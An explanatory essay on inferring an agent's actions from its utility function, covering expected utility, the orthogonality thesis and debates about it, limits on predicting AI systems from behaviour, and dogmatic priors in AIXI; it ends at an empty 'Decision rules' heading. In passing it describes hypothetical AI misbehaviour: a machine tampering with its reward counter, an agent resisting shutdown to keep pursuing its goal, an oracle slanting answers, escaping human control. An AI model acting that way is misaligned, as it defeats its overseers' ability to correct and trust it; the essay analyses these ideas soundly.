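# Inferring what an agent with a given utility function would do, and automating the inference

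## What does it mean to infer an agent's actions from its utility function?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Inferring an agent's actions from its utility function means combining these numbers with beliefs about what each action would lead to, then working out what the agent will do or what would be best for it to do.

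Economists have long predicted people's choices in this way. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use the method to study a machine before it exists or before it meets a new situation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) writes equations for unbuilt AI systems and examines the equations for harmful behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict a system's behaviour in settings where nobody can test its safety thoroughly.

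### The rule

An agent that knew exactly what each action would bring about could pick the action with the best result. Agents rarely know, so decision theorists weight each result by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has something to lug around, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walk is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. If the probability of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home is worth (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4 on average. Taking it is worth 5, so the walker should take it. This weighted average is the expected utility of an action:

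EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes.

Most agents make many choices in a row, and a sensible early choice depends on what the agent means to do later. The rule therefore applies to whole policies, a policy being a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it may meet. The probabilities come from the agent's world model, its beliefs about what would follow from each of its possible actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts the pieces together as follows. Fix a policy, and the world model gives a probability to every trajectory, meaning every complete course of events from the first step to the last. Multiply each trajectory's utility by its probability, add up, and do the same for every other policy. The agent follows the policy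 with the highest total:

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(τ | π) · U(τ)

Here π is a policy, τ is a trajectory, and "argmax" selects the policy that makes the sum largest. This is the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's own world model, which may be wrong. Levine imagines a delivery drone that has a harmless goal and pursues it without error, but leaves a pizza in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

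Hibbard works through the same calculation one step at a time, as if the agent and environment were taking turns. On the agent's turn, the calculation takes the highest value among the available actions, and on the environment's turn, it averages the values of all possible outcomes, weighted by the world model's probabilities. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later results count for less.

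### Advice and prediction

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it gets, and it can use one of two machines, once. Machine A makes 10 paperclips for certain. Machine B makes 30 with probability p and otherwise none. B's expected output is 30p, which is more than 10 only if p is greater than 1/3.

An observer who has inspected machine B believes that p = 0.5. On that belief, B is worth 15 paperclips, so the observer would advise the agent to use it. The agent believes that p = 0.2. On that belief, B is worth 6, so the agent uses A. The observer and the agent agree about the goal and the arithmetic but have different beliefs about p.

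The advice question is which action would best serve utility function U, judged by the asker's own beliefs, and the answer is B. The prediction question is which action an agent with utility function U will take, given its own beliefs and abilities, and the answer is A. An observer who confuses the two will wrongly expect the agent to use B, even if the observer knows a lot about paperclips. Knowing the true value of p does not help either, because the agent will choose A even if B in fact works nine times in ten. Only a change in the agent's beliefs would alter the prediction, and the observer's advice could cause that change if the agent trusted it.

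The formula doesn't specify which probabilities to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have interpreted P as a person's degree of belief, as objective chance, and as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Predicting an agent's actions requires the agent's own degrees of belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on checking the beliefs that language models report, uses separate symbols for the environment's actual probabilities and the agent's own, possibly mistaken, ones, and the agent in its equations maximises using its own. Bellot and colleagues likewise see no reason in principle to expect an AI system's internal model to match reality.

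The study of human choice has the same division. Expected utility theory can be used to advise people on how to decide or to predict how they will. According to the encyclopedia, the predictions fail in many real situations, but those failures do not settle whether the advice is good.

A small change to the example shows why the rule ranks policies rather than single actions. Suppose the agent has three days and can use one machine once per day. It believes there is a 0.2 probability that B works and will make 30 paperclips every day, and a 0.8 probability that B is broken and will never make any. Using A every day makes 30 paperclips in total. The agent could instead try B on the first day, then keep using it if it works and switch to A if it doesn't. That policy makes 90 paperclips with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8, an average of 34. So the agent starts with B, although with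 the same goal and the same confidence in B it would choose A if it had only one turn.

### How much the numbers mean

Some features of a utility function make no difference to what the agent does. Count each paperclip as 2 points and add 5 points whatever happens, and the agent that believes p = 0.2 now compares 25 for A with 17 for B. It still uses A. The general condition for preferring B shows why:

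p > (U(10) − U(0)) / (U(30) − U(0))

A constant added to every utility drops out of both differences, and a positive multiplier cancels between top and bottom. (A negative multiplier would turn the agent's preferences upside down.)

However, knowing how the agent ranks the outcomes is not enough to infer its action. Suppose the agent values additional paperclips less, so that 10 are worth 10 units of utility and 30 are worth only 15. It still prefers more to fewer, but the threshold for B rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the observer with p = 0.5 should now advise A. Daniel Bernoulli made this point about money in 1738. Paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper.

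The freedom to rescale also depends on the agent always picking the option with the highest utility, which many agents don't do. Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* predicts people's choices with a "softmax" rule, under which the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Someone who likes peaches best will probably take the peach but may take the orange. If the paperclip agent chose like this, with 10 for A and 6 for B, it would use B about 2% of the time. Dividing both numbers by ten would raise that to about 40%. Adding a constant to both still changes nothing, but the scale now measures how reliably the agent picks the better option.

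Expected utility also has rivals as a theory of rational choice. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on those rivals, calls expected utility the prevailing theory but lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Aversion to risk would matter here, because an agent that gave extra weight to the worst case might use A even at p = 0.5.

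### Which utility function?

So far the observer has known the agent's goal. In practice, an agent's stated objective may differ from its internal objective. A stated objective is a goal that someone has given the agent or that the agent claims to have, such as an instruction, a reward or a written specification. An internal objective is whatever the agent actually uses to rank its plans when it chooses between them.

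The gap is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where engineers train a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward. Levine cautions that the trained system often does not go on to seek that reward, especially in an environment unlike the one it trained in. For example, engineers might reward a machine for each paperclip it makes, and the machine might come to rank its plans by the reading on the factory's counter. The two objectives lead to the same predictions while the counter is accurate, but to different ones once the machine can turn the counter itself.

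People's stated goals can be inaccurate in a milder way, by being too specific. Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers* that language pushes people into declaring desires more specific than the ones they had. His example is a diner who asks for baked beans, and the waiter asks how many.

An agent that can be described by a utility function may not contain one. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls a utility function prescriptive if programmers write it into a machine's program, and descriptive if it summarizes preferences the agent has anyway. A machine built around a prescriptive function will pursue a new goal if programmers replace the function. Armstrong points out that humans and neural networks do not work from a clear and separate function of this kind.

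A descriptive utility function can still be exact. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, they do not reverse abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change its preference between them. The agent's utility function is then unique except for adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, neither of which affects its choices.

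Several philosophers have objected to concluding that an agent really maximises expected utility because it behaves as if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one can also represent the same agent as failing to maximise expected utility, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. This objection is a limited problem for someone who only wants to predict choices, because either description will do if it gives the right choices. It matters more to someone who hopes to find the function inside the agent, or who must infer the agent's goal from its behaviour alone.

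### Predicting, simulating and acting

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its moves. The player could trace the electrical energy through the circuits, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the physical stance. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. With a copy of the program, the player could follow its instructions to see what they produce, which is the design stance. This was already impractical for the best chess computers in 1971. The remaining option is to ask which move would be most rational given the goals of chess and the information the computer has, "including misinformation". Dennett calls this the intentional stance, a general method of predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

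In *True Believers*, Dennett describes how to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We first work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes.

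In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing such beliefs gives good predictions. By 1981 he held that anything the method predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the full sense, though the change doesn't affect the calculation.

Dennett acknowledged from the start that the method can fail. The observer may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, and even when the observer has these right, there may not be a single best move. The observer may also be a worse player than the computer. Finally, the program may have a flaw, which the observer cannot discover by reasoning about the best move.

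Simulation can catch that last kind of failure. Simulating an agent means running a copy or model of its decision process to see what it outputs. Suppose a fault in the paperclip agent's program makes it read its own probability of 0.2 as 0.8. An observer who reasons from the agent's goal and belief will predict A. A faithful copy of the program will contain the same fault and output B, as the agent will. But the observer needs the program to make the copy, and can't get it from the utility function. Reasoning from goals takes less work and needs far less access to the agent, but it assumes that the agent is competent.

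Neither method produces any paperclips. Armstrong imagines a computer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent grasp of physics, that works out the future course of events. He pairs it with an obedient agent inside the universe, which has a goal and takes the computer's advice. Together they would be as effective as any agent could be, but the computer alone only answers questions. Similarly, the observer of the two machines can work out, without switching on either, that B is the better choice and that the agent will use A.

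## Can an agent work out what serves a goal it does not share?

The observer in the paperclip example could see that machine B was the better choice without caring about paperclips. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky generalizes from cases like this in the Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose a strange alien credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty planning for this. We would ask how many paperclips a policy would produce, and search for one that produces a lot of them.

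Both questions are about facts. The output of a wire factory is the same whether the person asking about it loves paperclips or only wants the money. Yudkowsky points out that if we loved paperclips, we would still remember to harvest and eat food, because we could see which other activities help us make paperclips.

People who accept the offer make paperclips to gain wealth. Yudkowsky then removes the payment. If people can find policies that yield many paperclips, a machine could run the same search and carry out the policies it finds simply because it wants paperclips. He moves from a claim about planning, that people can work out what serves a goal they don't share, to a claim about what kinds of agent are possible.

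### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named that second claim the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

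Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as you could if the alien paid you to. The strong form would be false if the agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are. The alien's employees would not need that blind spot, so they might plan better than the agent.

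One argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is enormous, so some of them probably want paperclips. Yudkowsky concedes that this proves little, since the same reasoning would show that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic could accept that minds that want paperclips are possible but expect them to be feeble. But wanting paperclips need not spoil an agent's plans the way a false belief about arithmetic would. Even with no curiosity, an agent that wants paperclips would study electromagnetism if it could see that the knowledge would lead to more of them.

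Yudkowsky also draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. The question "How many paperclips will this policy produce?" contains no "ought". As Yudkowsky describes it, a paperclip maximiser only works out which actions lead to paperclips, and it doesn't disagree with us about right and wrong because it never considers the matter.

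Some goals fall outside the thesis. One of Arbital's examples is to make the SHA512 hash of a digital description of the whole universe equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that scrambles any data into a 512-bit number, and nobody knows how to make it produce a chosen result. We couldn't serve this goal however much the aliens paid. Another example is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Every policy fails equally at this, so there is nothing to search for. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that require an agent to think in a particular way, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. A planner can compare policies by their results, but this goal also depends on the agent's reasons.

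Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, because an agent with that goal would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, because an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down or if it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. He does allow impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, because an agent can have a goal without being able to serve it.

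### An oracle and a designer

Armstrong argues for the thesis by assembling an agent from two parts. The first is a superintelligent oracle, which does nothing except truthfully answer questions about the consequences of actions, and which foresees those consequences far better than any person could. The second is an AI of roughly human ability that has some goal G. This AI asks the oracle what each action it is considering would lead to, then takes the one whose result best achieves G. Together they act as a superintelligent agent with goal G, although the oracle does not have this goal itself. If we replace the human-level AI with one that has a different goal, the same oracle will serve that goal too.

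This depends on human-level AIs being able to have a wide range of goals, which Armstrong defends separately. People work hard at things they don't value for their own sake, such as filing papers or putting sharks into tanks, because an employer pays them or someone holds a gun to their head. The gun changes what they try to do but not how clever they are. Armstrong suggests that a single program could contain both the worker and the gunman. The gunman part could be quite simple, since it only has to tell whether its goal is being met and punish the rest of the program if not.

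Armstrong argues that if no superintelligence could have some goal G, nobody could build the oracle. He finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own possible actions. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that machines with certain goals have this skill and would lose it if their goals changed.

In his other argument, Armstrong imagines a designer with goal G and unlimited computing power, modeled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no real computer could run. The designer's task is to produce an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G as effectively as possible. Such a designer is impossible, but if it would succeed, then a program that pursues G effectively can exist in our world, even if nobody ever writes it.

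According to Armstrong, someone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient program with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and great knowledge of AI.
- A wealthy and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself.
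- The same goes for any alien society.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He thinks the claim about a human society achieving G is especially implausible given what we know of human nature. Yudkowsky's alien example supports the same point, since a society that earned a fortune from each paperclip would surely manage to make them.

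The list is less damaging to someone who thinks that only a few goals are out of reach. That person needs the claims on the list to be true of just one goal, and they may all be true of some very peculiar one. Someone who expects all superintelligent machines to become benevolent must accept the claims for nearly every goal, which is much harder. Armstrong makes a similar distinction about the machines people might build. He calls the view that they would all end up with one of a few goals "convergence", and the view that some large categories of goals are unreachable "incompleteness". He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

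Armstrong's reply to convergence is that designers who wanted G would try to stop their machine from drifting away from it, and convergence requires them to fail every time. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, an online discussion he started to collect arguments, a reader made the point more briefly by asking how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started trying to feed the hungry.

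### Would the combined agent work?

The human-level AI in Armstrong's construction has to think of the actions it asks about. The combined agent would therefore have superhuman foresight but could consider only actions that a human-level AI can think of. If the best way to make paperclips is a chemical process that nobody has imagined, the AI might get accurate answers about a hundred ordinary factories but would never ask about the process.

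The AI could solve this by asking better questions. It could first ask whether any plan of 1,000 characters would produce more than a billion paperclips. If so, it could ask whether one of those plans begins with A, then whether one begins with B, and so on, and repeat the process for each later character. With 26 letters and a space, this would take at most 26 questions per character, or 26,000 for the whole plan, and the AI would not have to think of any plans itself. But the oracle would have to answer questions about every possible plan at once, which may be vastly harder than predicting what a single plan would do. Armstrong describes an oracle that can report the likely consequences of particular policies and decisions. Yudkowsky's argument also requires the harder ability, because his planners must find a good policy as well as judge the ones they are given.

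The human-level AI must also recognise G in the oracle's answers. For paperclips it could ask for a number, provided that the oracle counts the same things as paperclips. A commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* objected that nobody gives a machine a reliable way to count real paperclips. The machine might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and report infinitely many. A human-level AI would recognise that this count was false if the oracle described the box, but not if the oracle gave only the number. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, and sets them aside. These problems are greater for more complex goals. An AI that wanted a family to be happy would have to ask about money, health, friendships and much else, and the plan might fail because of something it forgot to ask about.

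Finally, the oracle must be truthful. If it had goals of its own, it could steer the human-level AI without lying, by choosing which consequences to mention. Armstrong avoids this by defining an oracle as a system that answers accurately. But someone might hold that any mind capable of such answers would have its own goals and would slant what it said. This person can keep denying the thesis by accepting that oracles are impossible. Armstrong shows that the denial has this implication, but does not quite refute it.

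A construction that works in theory doesn't show what people could build, as Armstrong acknowledges. For agents we could build, he claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely, and he defends a weaker version in which high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that he and others nonetheless move from saying that such agents are possible to making a stronger claim about AI in practice. The name may contribute to this, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would be a claim about how often intelligence and good goals occur together. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more modest reading, on which training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal.

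On Arbital, Yudkowsky put his confidence in the thesis at 99%. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, commented there that he thought this was far too high. The only robust argument he saw applied to agents with unlimited computing power and had no bearing on efficiency. He thought a real system might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from spreading themselves instead of serving its overall goal, and that some goals might require more of this effort than others. He didn't expect the resulting disadvantage to be disastrous. In a simple model of two competing projects whose productivity varies widely by chance, he estimated that a project with a 5% handicap would still beat the other about 48% of the time.

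Christiano's doubt is about agents that have the goal themselves. If he is right, a machine that wanted paperclips might be slightly worse at making them than one that made them for pay, but the paid machine could still work out what to do.

### Advice without prediction

Yudkowsky and Armstrong both answer the advice question. The alien's employees rely on their own beliefs about steel and factories, and the human-level AI relies on what the oracle tells it. Neither the employees nor the AI need to know what another agent that wants paperclips believes.

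The prediction question is still open, because an agent with different beliefs may turn down the better machine, as in the two-machine example. To predict the agent's choice, an employee of the alien would have to ask the oracle about that particular agent, and the oracle would need to know the agent's beliefs and how well it reasons.

The two answers will agree if the agent has the same beliefs as the employee and plans equally well. In that case the employee can ask, "What would I do for the money?" The condition still applies under the strong form of the thesis, which implies that some possible agent could pursue paperclips at least as well as the employee, but the agent the employee is trying to predict may be a much worse planner.

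Bostrom treats prediction as a separate problem and thinks people may be able to solve it even for a superintelligent machine. An observer might know what goal the designers wanted and trust that they succeeded in building it in. If the machine began as a copy of a human mind, it might have kept that person's motives. An observer who knows almost nothing about the final goal can still look for things that would help with nearly any goal, such as staying in existence. This last approach predicts some of the agent's intermediate aims, but it may not predict its particular actions.

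Good advice often requires predicting how others will act. If rival manufacturers would respond to a new factory by buying up all the steel, the factory will make fewer paperclips than it has the capacity to make. An oracle must work out what the rivals will do to state the factory's output correctly.

### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

Most critics of the orthogonality thesis deny that a highly intelligent agent could have just any goal, but they can still accept that it could work out what would serve a goal it does not share. A benevolent superintelligence that wanted to stop a paperclip maximiser would have good reason to work out which policies produce the most paperclips. It would know the answer even if it refused to tell anyone else, though such a refusal would be a problem for Armstrong's oracle.

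Some philosophers use "rationality" in a sense that includes having reasonable goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom leaves that question open, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, refusing to call it intelligent will not make it any less powerful. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines intelligence as pursuing a goal and wisdom as questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing, so a system can have plenty of one and little of the other.

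The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that this narrow sense of intelligence creates a problem for people who worry about AI. In their view, a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about ethics. If a machine built to win at the board game Go can realise that being turned off would stop it from winning, they ask, why can't it also realise that killing everyone would be bad?

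Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a machine could certainly consider adopting a different goal, but it would use its present goal as the standard for deciding whether the other is better. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and would usually keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

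This reply assumes that learning what is right would not by itself change what the machine wants. *Against Coercion* (2026) presents the opposite view, that if objective moral values exist and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt those values whether or not its designers want it to. Häggström breaks this idea into three claims: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but concedes that most of his reply would fail if they were. He had told the biologist Patrik Lindenfors that a machine that gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this was a little circular, because it assumes that such a final goal can be stable.

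The claims behind the moral-motivation view have substantial support among philosophers. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. The survey doesn't show how many held both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

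Dung argues that even strong internalism would not stop the paperclip maximiser. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound moral advice, but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making sincere moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that declares killing to be wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

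Bostrom gives a different reply. Even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This is enough to defend the weak form of the thesis. Whether it also defends the strong form depends on whether the missing faculty is useful for anything else. If the faculty also helps with planning, the machine has the kind of gap in its abilities that the strong form rules out.

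The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that sharing a goal does help an agent work out what serves it. According to Dung, Railton thinks that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, an AI that became generally intelligent would probably acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is different from wanting to be moral. He adds that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems, for example, have become very skilled at going round in circles to collect points, which serves no further purpose. Dung leaves open whether this would still be true of a system that could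 handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises a computational objection. In an open environment, an action has too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to examine them all, which he calls the frame problem. He argues that values direct a mind to what is relevant, and that intelligence without them would get lost in the search. Language models pick up human values along with human knowledge from human writing, so Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

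His objection is serious for a machine that starts with only a count of paperclips and tries to score every possible future. It has less force against the alien's employees, who would use their ordinary human sense of what matters to pick out a few promising plans for a goal that none of them held. Heylighen describes language models similarly, saying that their goals come from the user's prompt and not from any drive of their own. If he is right, they already work towards goals they do not share.

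## What must be known besides the utility function?

To predict what an agent with a given utility function will do, an observer also needs to know the agent's world model, as in the case of the two paperclip machines. That model depends on the beliefs the agent started with. The observer must also know what rule the agent uses to choose and which options it considers.

### World models that fit the same behaviour

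An observer could try to learn an agent's world model by watching the agent. Bellot and colleagues work out mathematically how far this can succeed. They assume a well-informed observer, who knows what the AI is trying to maximise and has records of what follows from each possible decision in a familiar environment. They also assume that the AI is "grounded" in that environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct. The observer can then easily predict what the AI will do in the familiar environment by calculating the expected utility of each decision from the records, but prediction gets harder when the environment changes.

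Their example is an AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on hidden traits such as fitness, which divide patients into five equally common types. A recovery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the expected utility of a treatment is the share of patients who recover. In the familiar environment this is 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

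Suppose the AI must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models the AI might have, where T0 and T1 are the treatments.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | T0, familiar | T1, familiar | T0, Model X | T1, Model X | T0, Model Y | T1, Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
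| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models match the familiar environment, so they fit the observer's records equally well. They are also the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They differ for the other three types, because nobody has seen what happens to those patients when their blood pressure is 1. An AI with Model X will keep prescribing treatment 1, and an AI with Model Y will switch to treatment 0.

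Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer must find an alternative that the AI would prefer under every world model that fits the records. Their first theorem gives an exact test of whether the observer can do this when the change to the situation fixes a variable at a known value.

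In the medical example, the test compares the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. The observer has seen how patients with a blood pressure of 1 respond, and they make up 40% of the total. At worst, treatment 1 cures only the 40% it has already cured in this group and fails everyone else. At best, treatment 0 cures the 20% it has already cured in this group and all of the remaining 60%:

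0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if this number were positive. Testing whether treatment 0 must beat treatment 1 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

Suppose instead that 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half. The test would then give 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. An AI is therefore easier to predict in a new situation if the new conditions were already common in the old one.

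Whenever the test fails, one can construct two world models that fit the records but lead to opposite choices, so analyzing the same records more cleverly doesn't help. Records from other environments in which the AI is also grounded can help, because they rule out some of the models.

The observer can infer less without knowing how the environment will change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. Some data from the new environment may narrow the possibilities, but not always enough to rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues imagine moving the medical AI to an older population, in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1. Their method cannot rule out either treatment, even if the AI and the observer both know this figure.

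### Less perfect agents

Real systems may not meet these conditions, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment are slightly wrong, more world models become possible. If the error is at most 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the results of the two tests fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI instead fails to notice small differences in expected utility, the result must exceed some threshold above zero before the observer can rule anything out.

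The AI's internal objective may also differ from the outcome in the records. Suppose the AI uses its own definition of health, under which at least 90% of the recorded recoveries are healthy. The two results are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's definition relates to recovery, both results fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the records are useless for predicting the AI's choice.

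Knowledge about causes can make the AI more predictable. For example, blood pressure and recovery may be correlated partly because fitness affects both. If the observer and the AI both know that some recorded trait accounts for all such shared influences, fewer world models remain possible.

These limits apply to an observer who must rely on behaviour alone, and the theorems do not show how often real systems will encounter changes that make the test fail. Bellot and colleagues hope that their results will encourage work on designing or discovering AI systems' world models.

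### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer may want to know whether an AI thinks it is treating people fairly. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition on which an AI intends to be fair if it believes that each decision would turn out equally well for a person who had belonged to a different group. Suppose 70% of women recover with some treatment. The AI may believe that all the treated women would have recovered if they had been men, or that none would. The recovery rate it believes they would have had as men, minus their actual rate, could therefore be anything from +0.3 to −0.7, and no record of actual patients can narrow that range.

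The same is true for any recovery rate. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so behaviour alone can never prove that an AI intends to be unfair or show that it is close to fair.

We can infer a little more about harm from behaviour. Here, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have been better off with some default treatment. Treatment 1 fails 40% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. Given only these rates, the AI could believe that the patients treatment 1 fails are the same people treatment 0 would cure, so that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms 40% of patients, or that they are entirely different people and treatment 1 harms nobody. But it can't believe that treatment 1 harms more than 40%.

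### Prior beliefs

Differences between world models don't always disappear with experience, so two agents that start with different beliefs may keep acting differently even after seeing the same evidence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can happen even with AIXI, the ideal agent on which Armstrong modeled his designer.

AIXI begins with a prior, a set of probabilities it holds before it has seen anything. The prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, and more to those that shorter programs could produce. A program's length depends on the programming language. If AIXI only predicted a sequence of symbols, the choice of language would matter little, since changing it would change the total number of mistakes by at most a constant. But AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what it learns.

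Leike and Hutter use this to make AIXI follow almost any policy they like. To make it always use machine A, for example, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes the agent nearly certain that doing anything else leads to "hell", where it gets zero reward forever. As long as the agent uses machine A, it sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary environment, so its experience never gives it a reason to change its mind.

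Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst, hell, is worth 0. Leike and Hutter can set the prior so that the agent always remains about 99% sure that using any machine other than A leads to hell. Trying another machine is then worth less than 0.01, even if avoiding hell would mean getting the best possible future. The agent will keep using machine A as long as it expects doing so to earn more than 0.01.

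The policy can be very poor. Suppose the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right, whereas random guessing would get half right. With the dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps following the policy, and every prediction it makes maximises its expected reward given its beliefs.

Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but it is hard to say which priors are natural. One could require that programs in the chosen language be easy to translate into some standard language, but someone then has to choose the standard. A less extreme prior can have a similar effect. An agent that strongly believes machine B would burn the factory down will never switch B on, so it will never find out that B is safe, even if it learns everything there is to know about machine A.

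Some agents can escape the effects of a dogmatic prior. For example, threats about the distant future cannot deter an agent that predicts digits and cares only about its next reward. An agent that looks far enough ahead will also learn to act well in certain environments where no mistake is permanent. Designers can also make an agent explore more than it calculates is best, though it would then sometimes take actions that it has good reason to think are dangerous.

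The result means that an observer who knows an agent's goal and everything it has ever seen may still need to know its beliefs to predict what it will do next.

### Decision rules

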